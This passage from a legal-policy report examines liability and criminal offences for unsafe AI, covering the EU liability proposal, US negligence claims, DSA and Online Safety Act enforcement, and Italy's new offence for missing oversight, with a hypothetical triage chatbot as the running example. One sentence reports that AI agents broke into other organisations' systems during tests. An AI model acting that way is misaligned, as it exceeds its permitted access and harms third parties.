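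It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a breach of a duty of care had caused the AI system's output. For a deployer, such breaches included failing to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions or to suspend it when necessary. Victims could therefore have relied directly on neglected oversight in court, which the Product Liability Directive allows only in part.

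Suppose an ambulance service never checked its licensed triage system, and the system put a stroke patient at the back of the queue. Once the patient had proved the failure to monitor, the court could have presumed that this failure caused the wrong ranking. He would still have had to prove that the ranking delayed his treatment and made his condition worse. Italy's 2026 decree contains its own presumption of causation.

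Critics thought the proposal was too timid. Hacker called the two directives a "half-hearted approach" that relied on disclosure and narrow presumptions, and proposed strict liability for some high-risk systems. In *FLI AI Liability Directive*, a position paper for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Fernandez (2023) called for strict liability for general-purpose systems and a requirement that providers of other high-risk systems disprove fault.

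The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the EU AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Commission also defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

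Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation. But her opponents may expect too much of the old proposal, which mainly made it easier to prove claims that national law already allowed. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. A manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, and businesses cannot claim under the directive. A firm that loses data to another company's experimental agent must therefore rely mainly on national law.

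### Claims against AI developers in the United States

In the United States, people injured by AI can sue for negligence under state law. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, compares a careless developer with a driver who runs a red light. If nobody is hurt, the driver may get a traffic ticket, but no one can sue him for negligence. Once someone is injured, the developer cannot easily blame the model for acting unpredictably, because releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself careless.

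What counts as reasonable care is less clear. Choi suggests courts might treat AI developers like doctors, whom they judge by the customs of the profession. This would protect developers who follow a respectable minority approach. It could also protect bad practices that are common across the profession, though Choi thinks courts could still penalise obviously unacceptable ones. Releasing a medical service without any review should count as obviously unacceptable.

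Injured people can also claim that the product's design was defective. In many states they must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. A triage patient might propose a system that recommends an ambulance whenever it is uncertain. She could also propose human review of the riskiest answers, but the jury would compare two versions of the service, so how the company organises its staff would matter only indirectly.

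The developer may argue that it provides a service or speech rather than a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered this argument in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. She let product-liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no final ruling. Her distinction would be hard to apply to a triage service, where the advice itself is the danger.

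The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would create a federal claim against their developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Victims, the US attorney general and the states could all sue. The bill has not become law, and it would not require developers to run an oversight programme.

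### Strict liability for the most advanced models

Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and releasing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which already carries strict liability.

Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger as a possible disaster, because some companies could not pay for the disaster itself. For example, if a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a loss of 10 billion, the expected loss is 10 million a year. A developer with assets of 500 million can pay no more than that, so it expects to pay only 500,000 a year, which leaves a gap of 9.5 million. If the same weakness also causes a minor accident in one year out of ten, a court could close the gap by adding punitive damages of 95 million to each minor case. The developer could afford that amount and would then bear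 the full expected cost.

The method works only if smaller accidents come before disasters and courts can estimate the probabilities, at least roughly. Neither condition is certain to hold. Weil would also require liability insurance, which would give an insurer a financial stake before any accident.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill from July 2026, would limit strict liability to catastrophes, and victims would not have to prove a defect. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. The harm must exceed about 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, in a single event or over any 12 months. Developers that publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work)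 would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had adapted the model.

The triage company's small specialised model falls outside the bill. Suppose the company had built its service on another developer's very large model. In the first section's calculation, 10,000 people a year received dangerously reassuring advice. If one in a hundred of them died because of it, the deaths would reach the threshold, and the large developer would be strictly liable. The bill would exempt the triage company as a deployer, even though it employed no reviewers and was best placed to notice the deaths. The company could still be sued for ordinary negligence.

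### Careful and careless companies

Supporters of strict liability argue mainly from deterrence. A company that pays for every injury will look for the cheapest ways to prevent injuries, including ones that no regulator has thought of. Courts do not have to decide how much care was appropriate, a question Fernandez considers too complex for judges to settle case by case for general-purpose AI. Strict liability also discourages a company from releasing a system that is too dangerous even with every reasonable precaution.

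The usual objection to strict liability is that it treats careful and careless firms alike, because a firm must pay once someone is injured and cannot use its safety work as a defence. In the following example, a triage company spends 5 million a year on reviewers, who reduce injuries from 30 to 10, and each injury costs 500,000 in damages.

| Yearly figures | Careful company | Careless company |
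|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewers | 5 million | 0 |
| Injured patients | 10 | 30 |
| Total cost under strict liability | 10 million | 15 million |
| Total cost under negligence, if courts make no mistakes | 5 million | 15 million |

The objection is partly right. Strict liability doubles the careful company's costs, even though it did everything it reasonably could. But it still ends up 5 million better off than its rival, so it has a good reason to keep its reviewers.

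Companies have a stronger financial incentive to employ reviewers under negligence than under strict liability if courts can tell careful companies from careless ones. If injured patients can prove carelessness in only one case out of three, the careless company pays 5 million in damages, the same amount the careful company spends on reviewers. Below that rate, carelessness is cheaper. The case for strict liability therefore depends on how badly courts judge precautions inside an AI company. Patients would have to prove causation under either rule, and both rules are weaker when injuries go undetected.

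Strict liability is meant to make companies use their superior knowledge of the risks. Choi objects that if developers do not know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, liability only penalises them for operating. This is a serious concern for the most advanced models, though people who think such models should not yet be on the market may welcome that penalty. It matters much less for the triage service, where the company could find its errors with ordinary clinical tests.

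Hacker would vary the rule according to the system's purpose. Medical AI and self-driving cars should not injure anyone, so he favours strict liability for high-risk systems like these. A credit-scoring system has to reject some applicants even when it works perfectly, so compensating all of them would make no sense. For such systems, he would have courts presume a defect and causation, and let the company rebut the presumptions. He also wants safe harbours based on measurable standards, so that careful firms get some of the recognition they would not get under pure strict liability.

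These arguments concern civil damages. It is much harder to justify convicting a company that took every reasonable precaution.

### What a patient could claim

In 2027 a woman in Germany consults a version of the triage service that was substantially modified after the new rules took effect. It tells her to rest, and she suffers lasting heart damage. She can sue under the German law implementing the Product Liability Directive without proving that the company was careless.

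She would begin with her conversation log and a cardiologist's opinion that her symptoms called for an ambulance. If the court found her claim plausible, it could order the company to disclose its tests and any similar complaints. The company's failure to read the complaints would not excuse it from producing them.

Causation would probably be the main dispute, because the heart attack had begun before she opened the app. Her cardiologist would have to explain how much damage earlier treatment would have prevented. If missed heart attacks are a typical result of the service's errors, the court should presume causation, but the company could try to show that treatment would have come too late anyway. If she wins, she can recover her medical costs, lost income and, as far as German law allows, compensation for pain. She normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known,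 about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

An American patient could claim negligence, and the lack of reviewers would be central to her case, whereas it is mostly background under the European directive.

If the German woman had called an ambulance anyway and recovered fully, she would have no claim under the directive or in negligence unless the episode had caused some other recognised injury, such as a psychological illness. The other 20 million users have also relied on a service that nobody checks, but they cannot claim compensation either.

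A safety authority could act at this stage if it had evidence that the product was dangerous. Once the EU AI Act's duties apply to the service, an authority could also act because the company has no oversight programme. Approved consumer organisations may also ask a court to stop breaches of certain EU laws, including the EU AI Act, if the breaches could harm consumers collectively. An injunction might force the company to hire reviewers, but users would receive no compensation from it for having been at risk.

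## How platform regulation compares

Some platform law already bases safety duties on how many people a service reaches. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must study each year how their services could harm the public, and the European Commission can fine them if they do this badly. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes comparable duties on services of any size. Both laws were written mainly for social media and search engines, so they cover AI systems only in part.

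### What the largest services must do under the DSA

The strictest duties apply once a platform or search engine averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission has designated it. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, puts the number of designated services at 28. A newly designated service has four months to comply.

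The company must first assess its risks, then repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the subjects of the assessment, including illegal content, minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The company must consider how its own design choices affect these risks, for example how its recommendation algorithm might spread harmful posts. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.

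An independent auditor, paid by the company, checks every year whether the company has met these duties. If the auditor is not satisfied, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations, or why it won't. The company must publish the assessment and the audit report, without confidential passages. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study the risks.

Article 41 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a compliance function that is independent of the staff who run the service and has enough authority and resources, as well as access to top management. Its head reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. The management body must review the company's approach to risk at least once a year. This is close to an oversight programme, but the compliance officers monitor and advise, and the DSA does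 not give them the power to switch off a dangerous feature.

A company that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and daily penalties if it ignores the decision. Like the EU AI Act, the DSA follows design A, which penalises a company solely for lacking the programme.

### The first fines

On 5 December 2025 the Commission imposed the first penalty under the DSA, fining X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for breaking three transparency rules that had little to do with risk assessment. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and exposed them to scams, and its public archive of advertisements was unreliable. X also obstructed researchers who wanted data, the third breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines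 X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The European Commission's fine against X was lower than expected, and the Commission did not base it on the revenues of Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's compliance plan.

On 28 May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million, making it the first company fined specifically for a poor risk assessment. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods, and did not properly examine how its recommendations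 and influencer promotions might spread them.

The Commission did not have to show that a Temu product had injured anyone, but to prove that Temu had underestimated the risk, it needed some idea of how large the risk was. It therefore collected evidence of danger. Independent testers bought goods on the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of some chemical or had loose parts that could suffocate a child.

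To challenge a poor assessment of a triage system, a regulator would probably have to do something similar, such as running test cases through the system. It would be easier to act against a company with no assessment at all. The Temu case took 19 months from the formal opening to the fine.

More cases of this kind are pending. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a survey for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission provisionally called Meta's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", and that it also criticised the risk assessments of four pornography sites.

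On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had neglected the risk of scam advertisements as well. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that this risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. If the Commission confirms its findings, companies will not be able to satisfy the DSA just by reporting the same risk every year. Meta can still contest the findings.

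### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI must meet the additional duties for such services by January 2027. The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). ChatGPT's search function does this and had 159.1 million users in the EU.

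It is less clear whether the duties extend to ordinary chat, in which ChatGPT often answers without searching. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. This seems sensible for medical questions, because if the same model gives both kinds of answer, there is little reason to examine its advice on chest pain only when it has searched the web. But the Commission has not settled the point, and it designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service.

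The strictest DSA duties apply to an image generator only if it is part of a designated platform or search engine. A standalone app that makes images for one user at a time is normally not subject to them, however popular it is.

### The Online Safety Act

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. The Act applies to search services and to services where users share content with one another, if they have links with the UK (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing). It sets no minimum number of users, so it can cover a small web forum.

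Each of these services must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content, a phrase also used in British workplace regulations. If children are likely to use the service, it must carry out a second assessment of the risks to them. It must then take proportionate steps to keep illegal content away from users, remove it quickly, protect children from harmful material and handle complaints. The illegal-content duties began in March 2025 and the children's duties in July 2025.

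A company only has to send its assessment to Ofcom if Ofcom formally asks for it, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*. A missing assessment can therefore go unnoticed for some time. Under the DSA, by contrast, the largest services have to publish theirs.

Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom could impose the larger fine for the missing checks alone, without finding a child who had watched the videos.

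In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site or payment companies to stop serving it. It can do so only while the breach continues. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, suggests removing this condition so that Ofcom could act in advance against sites that might easily return.

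Managers seldom face criminal liability under the Act, and a poor company risk assessment is not enough to make them liable. The offences mostly involve defying the regulator. A senior manager whom the company has named to Ofcom can be guilty if the company withholds information or gives false answers and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this. Disobeying a final Ofcom decision on certain child-protection duties is also an offence, and officers who consented to the failure or caused it by neglect can be guilty alongside the company.

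The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added a similar offence for decisions about intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Under all of these rules, a person can only be guilty of ignoring a demand that Ofcom has made, so a manager does not commit an offence just by never hiring safety staff.

### The British gap for chatbots

Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not regulate a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Images that a chatbot creates without searching are generally outside the Act too, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot.

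On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to close this gap by making it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes. The government preferred to extend Ofcom's regime, so the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers apply existing online-safety duties to "AI services", a term broad enough to include chatbots.

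The power alone imposes no duties on chatbot companies. In October 2026 Woodhouse still described the Act as covering only search services and services for sharing content, apart from its age checks for pornography.

The same law makes it a crime to make, possess or supply software for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. Osborne Clarke says the offences apply to companies as well as individuals and are aimed at specially adapted models and "nudification" tools. They are probably a poor fit for a general-purpose chatbot whose owner merely neglected the safeguards.

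### The inquiries into Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that this produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. It also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had about 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

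Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 under sections 9 to 12 and 20 to 22 of the Online Safety Act, which set out the duties on risk assessment, safety and complaints. It could investigate X, where users shared the images, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. Britain's data-protection regulator started its own inquiry on 3 February.

The European Commission followed with an investigation on 26 January. It covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* gives the legal basis as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the DSA. Articles 34 and 35 contain the duties to assess and mitigate risks, and Article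 42 concerns reporting. A Commission official said at the time that X seemed not to have made a separate assessment when it introduced Grok's features in Europe.

Neither inquiry had led to a finding or a fine by early December 2026. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content after X corrected a fault in its age checks (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and it made no finding on X's duties to protect children. It is still investigating whether X's illegal-content risk assessment was adequate. Malaysia and the Philippines acted much faster, blocking Grok and then restoring access after xAI said it had added safeguards.

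Vergnolle examined X's three annual DSA reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok, whether as part of its own service or as a related system. Her argument is convincing for the version of Grok that answers people in public posts on X, where the images spread. The omission also shows a weakness in the DSA, because the company decides first what its assessment will cover and can leave out the riskiest feature. An offence of failing to assess an AI system would need to prevent this, for instance by specifying which connected systems must be assessed.

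The EU's new AI Act ban on nudification tools covers an app with a million users, which is too small to have to carry out the DSA's yearly assessment. Vergnolle doubts whether the EU needed the ban when it could have enforced the DSA vigorously, and she may be right about the platform X.

### Section 230 and the American verdicts

The United States has no federal counterpart to these yearly assessments. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents many lawsuits against platforms, because courts may not treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the platform. The protection does not cover federal crimes or content that the platform helped to create.

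Injured users have therefore sued over the design of platforms. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after three young men died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The claim concerned Snap's own product, so Section 230 did not apply.

Two juries reached verdicts against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. The jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen and consider features such as endless scrolling. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer-protection law in a case about child safety on its platforms. Because the state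 brought that case, the penalties did not depend on compensating a particular child.

Such verdicts may lead companies to check their products earlier. But the Los Angeles case was an ordinary negligence claim, so a user can bring a similar one only after being injured.

Section 230 would probably not protect the triage company. Its system writes the advice, so the company could hardly argue that someone else provided it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section as members of Congress, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. The question is harder when a chatbot mainly repeats what it found on other people's websites.

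### Platform duties and endangerment liability

The table compares these rules with an endangerment offence of design B, which requires both a missing oversight programme and concrete danger.

| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act | American design claims | Endangerment offence (design B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | Search or sharing between users, with UK links | An injury, in private suits | A danger to someone |
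| What the authority or claimant must prove | Breach of a duty, such as a poor risk assessment | Breach of a duty, such as a poor risk assessment | Careless or defective design that caused the injury | No adequate programme, and a danger that resulted |
| Main sanction | Fine of up to 6% of turnover | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of revenue | Damages | Criminal conviction |
| Who answers | The company | The company, and managers in a few cases | The company | Individuals, the company or both, depending on the law |

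Counting users is more practical than judging danger, because a company can usually tell in advance whether it is near 45 million users, and a regulator can find out without understanding the algorithm. But the number of users is a crude guide to a service's potential harm. A recipe site with 50 million users is less dangerous than a triage service with 20 million. A legislature could set a lower threshold for services that give medical advice, or combine the number of users with the type of use.

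The two approaches also differ in who is held responsible. The company pays a DSA fine, and the executive who cut the safety team may have left by then. An endangerment offence can apply to that executive personally, which may deter more, but a prosecutor then has to prove what one person did or neglected. It is easier to hold the company responsible for a yearly assessment that dozens of employees prepare.

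### Whether the triage service would be covered

The triage company's 20 million users would not reach the DSA threshold even if they all lived in the EU. More users would not change the result, because the service neither publishes what its users write nor searches the web in general. If a patient asked ChatGPT the same question and it searched the web for an answer, OpenAI's duties from January 2027 would cover the risk of bad advice, since they extend to users' physical well-being.

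Britain's Online Safety Act does not apply to the chatbot if it answers from its own model, because it talks to one patient at a time and produces no pornography. If it searches several medical databases before it answers, it might count as a search service, and the company would then need a risk assessment. The maximum fine for a breach would be £18 million, several times the €3 million that the company could owe under the EU AI Act.

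That assessment would still miss the main danger. The Online Safety Act covers illegal content and content harmful to children, and telling an adult with chest pain to lie down is neither. The new power over AI services would not help, because it covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. A British prosecutor would have a better chance with the 1974 workplace-safety Act.

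## Italy makes missing safety measures or human oversight a crime, 2025 to 2026

Since 30 September 2026, it has been a crime in Italy to leave a high-risk AI system without suitable technical safety measures or human oversight when this puts people's lives or safety in concrete danger, even if nobody is injured. The offence, Article 437-bis of the Penal Code, follows design B, which combines a missing programme with concrete danger. The article does not require an ethics committee or a published safety framework.

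The offence is unusual in Europe. Meta says in *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*, a paper for the Italian parliament opposing the draft, that Denmark is the only other EU country so far to have backed the AI Act with criminal provisions, and that Denmark's provisions allow only fines.

### From delegation to decree

In Law 132 of 23 September 2025, the Italian parliament authorised the government to legislate on AI by decree, within principles set by parliament. Under Article 24, the government was to create offences for failing to adopt safety measures in AI systems where the failure creates a concrete danger, and could punish negligence as well as intent. Picotti complained that the law would produce new offences without clear guiding criteria. Maiello (2025) also had doubts about how the government might draft them, and asked whether heavy use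 of AI would lead to a new phase of defensive medicine.

The Council of Ministers approved a draft on 10 June 2026. Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) contains the text sent to parliament and the government's explanatory report. Ministers approved the final version on 4 August. It became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September, published in issue 214 of the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, on 15 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

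The draft contained a second offence, which parliament had not explicitly requested. It punishes outsiders who unlawfully alter a high-risk system and so create a concrete danger. The government reasoned that it would be illogical to punish a company for leaving its system open to tampering but not the person who tampers with it. That makes sense as policy, but parliament's delegation concerned omissions. A defendant might therefore argue that the government exceeded its authority, and Italy's Constitutional Court can strike down a decree on that ground.

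### Who can commit the offence

In the draft quoted by Meta, the offence applied to "anyone" who omitted the measures in the design, training, production, marketing or professional use of a high-risk system. The government says it chose this list of activities to cover the provider, importer, distributor and deployer, all of whom have duties under the EU AI Act.

Only individuals can go to prison, so a prosecutor has to find the person in the company who should have acted. At the triage company, that is more likely to be the chief executive who refused to pay for reviewers than an engineer who asked for them. Meta objected that an offence covering "anyone" does not reflect the AI Act's division of duties by role, and that several companies in one group might face charges for the same omission although only one of them controlled the system. It asked for the offence to be limited to people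 who had a specific duty and actual control.

The government partly addressed this in August. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, reports that the final version has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. If that is now the only rule for deployers, an ambulance service that licensed the triage system would not be responsible for the model's technical safeguards, and its managers could not be convicted for negligence. The limit on responsibility for safeguards would be reasonable, because an ambulance service can train its dispatchers but cannot redesign the model. However, a manager who forgot about oversight would also escape criminal liability.

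Before that change, Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI* suggested that users could protect themselves by contractually requiring suppliers to provide certificates and to report incidents and new findings. Such terms would help an ambulance service deal with technical faults, but would not excuse it for having no trained dispatcher who could overrule the system.

### What has to be missing

The draft covered technical safety measures and human oversight, the subject of Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act. The technical measures had to be suitable to prevent malfunctions or alterations of the system. NT+ Diritto describes the final offence in similar terms.

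The word "malfunction" may be hard to apply in a case about medical advice. A triage model can run exactly as its engineers built it and still miss one heart attack in twenty. The company might argue that this is the normal error rate of a statistical system. A prosecutor would answer that a triage service has failed at its only job if it tells a person with a heart attack to rest. The prosecutor's view seems more natural, but it is open to argument because criminal courts are not supposed to extend an offence by analogy.

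The human oversight part is simpler for the prosecution because the triage company employs no reviewers, so the court would not have to decide how many are enough.

According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the judge must assess whether the missing measures were adequate to prevent typical malfunctions, rather than the exact one that occurred. The distinction matters for systems that learn from data because their individual errors are hard to predict. For example, wrong advice about chest pain is a typical malfunction of a triage system.

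### High-risk systems only

The decree takes its definitions from the AI Act. Rinaldini warns companies that they must examine each system, because their line of business does not determine whether it is high-risk. A furniture manufacturer that uses AI to filter job applications may be running a high-risk system. But a system on the Act's list may fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, unless it profiles people.

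Article 437-bis poses little risk to the furniture manufacturer, because a bad hiring decision rarely endangers anyone's life. The offence is more likely to matter in medicine, emergency services, industrial machinery and critical infrastructure. It mostly does not cover general-purpose chatbots, even those with hundreds of millions of users, because they are high-risk systems only if someone supplies them for a high-risk purpose.

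The triage company's managers cannot be guilty under this article if its service is not high-risk, however dangerous its advice. Whether the service is high-risk is the classification problem described earlier.

### Proving concrete danger

An omission is not enough for a conviction. Rinaldini stresses that it must also have caused a situation of danger.

Suppose the woman from the first section, who recovered because her daughter ignored the service's advice and called an ambulance, lives in Bari. The advice put her life in danger, but the prosecutor has to link that danger to the missing oversight. Reviewers would probably have seen her conversation too late. A better argument is that months of earlier reviews would have revealed that the system misses heart attacks, and that someone with the power to stop it would have done so before she used it. This argument is convincing if the service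 had been running for two years when she used it, but weak if it was in its first week.

The prosecutor may not need to find her, because the offence also covers danger to public safety, which in Italian law means the safety of an indefinite number of people. The earlier calculation of 10,000 users a year receiving wrongly reassuring advice fits that idea fairly well. Prosecutors could support it by running written cases through the system, as the researchers at Mount Sinai did. A cautious court would probably still want some real conversations, because the danger has to be concrete and a test with invented patients shows only what could happen.

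### Intent and gross negligence

The main offence requires intent, so the accused must at least have known that the measures were missing. It is less clear whether he must also have known of the danger. The government writes in its explanatory report that the conduct is punishable only if a concrete danger arises, and Italian law does not require intent for some conditions of punishability. Rinaldini treats the danger as part of the offence itself, in which case intent would normally have to cover it.

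The difference could decide the triage case. If the manager's intent only has to cover the omission, he is guilty once he deliberately employs no reviewers and a danger follows. If it has to cover the danger too, he can say he believed the system was safe. That defence would be easy to maintain if the company had never tested the system, but hard if tests had shown it was unsafe.

The draft therefore also punished gross negligence. This closed much of the gap left by offences that require awareness, because a manager who never thought about oversight can still be grossly negligent. The government says it excluded ordinary negligence because technical standards change quickly and national, European and international ones coexist, so the criminal law should deal only with glaring failures of care. Il Sole 24 Ore predicts that judges will draw on medical cases to decide how serious the negligence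 was, and will consider the accused's role, the testing done and how new the technology was.

Running a medical service for 20 million people without any clinical review looks like a glaring failure on any of these criteria. Rinaldini worries about more careful firms. She hopes courts will not read gross negligence so broadly that every technical error leads to a conviction, because complex systems can have effects that even a diligent operator does not foresee.

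### The penalties, and Meta's account of them

Under the draft, a person who intentionally omitted the measures faced one to five or two to eight years in prison, depending on the danger. Only unlawful alteration could lead to ten years. Meta was therefore wrong about omissions when it told parliament that the offence carried three to ten years for creating a concrete danger to life or safety.

| Conduct and danger | June draft | Published decree, as summarised by NT+ Diritto |
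|---|---|---|
| Omission, danger to life or individual safety | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omission, danger to public safety | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omission, danger to state security | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Alteration, danger to life or individual safety | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Alteration, danger to public safety | 3 to 10 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Alteration, danger to state security | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 10 years |

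NT+ Diritto's summary implies that the government moved danger to public safety into the lower penalty range before publication. Studio Cataldi's *IA* likewise mentions a higher penalty for omissions only where state security is in danger. Both summaries are brief and may have simplified the text. If they are accurate, the triage company's managers would face at most five years instead of eight for endangering many unidentified users.

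Meta has a better case on negligence, although it exaggerates the length of the sentences. It says the draft risks treating careless omissions like serious intentional crimes. In the draft, gross negligence reduced the penalty by between a sixth and a third, so a range of one to five years became a minimum of eight months and a maximum of four years and two months. A manager who never considered the danger could therefore receive a sentence close to the maximum for one who knew about it.

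### The workplace offence behind it

The government placed the new article directly after Article 437 because the two have a similar structure. Article 437 punishes anyone who intentionally fails to install equipment or signs meant to prevent workplace disasters or accidents, or who removes or damages them. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, rising to three to ten years if a disaster or accident follows.

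Article 437 is best known for its use after a fire killed seven workers at ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin in December 2007. Courts convicted managers of manslaughter and of the Article 437 offence because the production line had no automatic fire-suppression system. They also fined the company €1 million. Prosecutors may also use Article 437 before an accident happens.

The AI offence is narrower than Article 437 in one respect, because it requires concrete danger, which Article 437 does not mention. But its penalties for negligence are much harsher. Negligently leaving out workplace safety equipment is a separate offence under Article 451, with a maximum of one year in prison or a small fine.

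Factory managers also have more guidance than AI companies. Decades of regulations specify where a machine needs a guard and a building needs an alarm. An inspector can see that a sprinkler is missing, but experts may disagree about whether a triage model needs a hundred test cases or a thousand. The analogy works best when an AI company has left out a whole safeguard, such as a way to switch the system off.

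### Company liability under Decree 231

Under Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, an Italian criminal court can impose sanctions on a company for certain offences by its managers or staff, although the company itself does not commit a crime in the ordinary sense. Decree 160 added Article 437-bis to the list of those offences through a new Article 25-vicies.

According to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, a company is liable only if a senior manager or subordinate committed the offence in its interest or to its advantage. A breach of the AI Act or a single algorithmic error is not enough on its own. Outsourcing the technical work does not automatically protect the company. The advantage can be money saved on safety checks or staff, or an earlier launch. The triage company would easily meet this condition because it saves the whole cost of clinical review.

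Rinaldini adds that a company can be liable even if investigators never identify the individual offender. This is useful in AI cases, where dozens of people may have shaped a system and none clearly had the job of supervising it.

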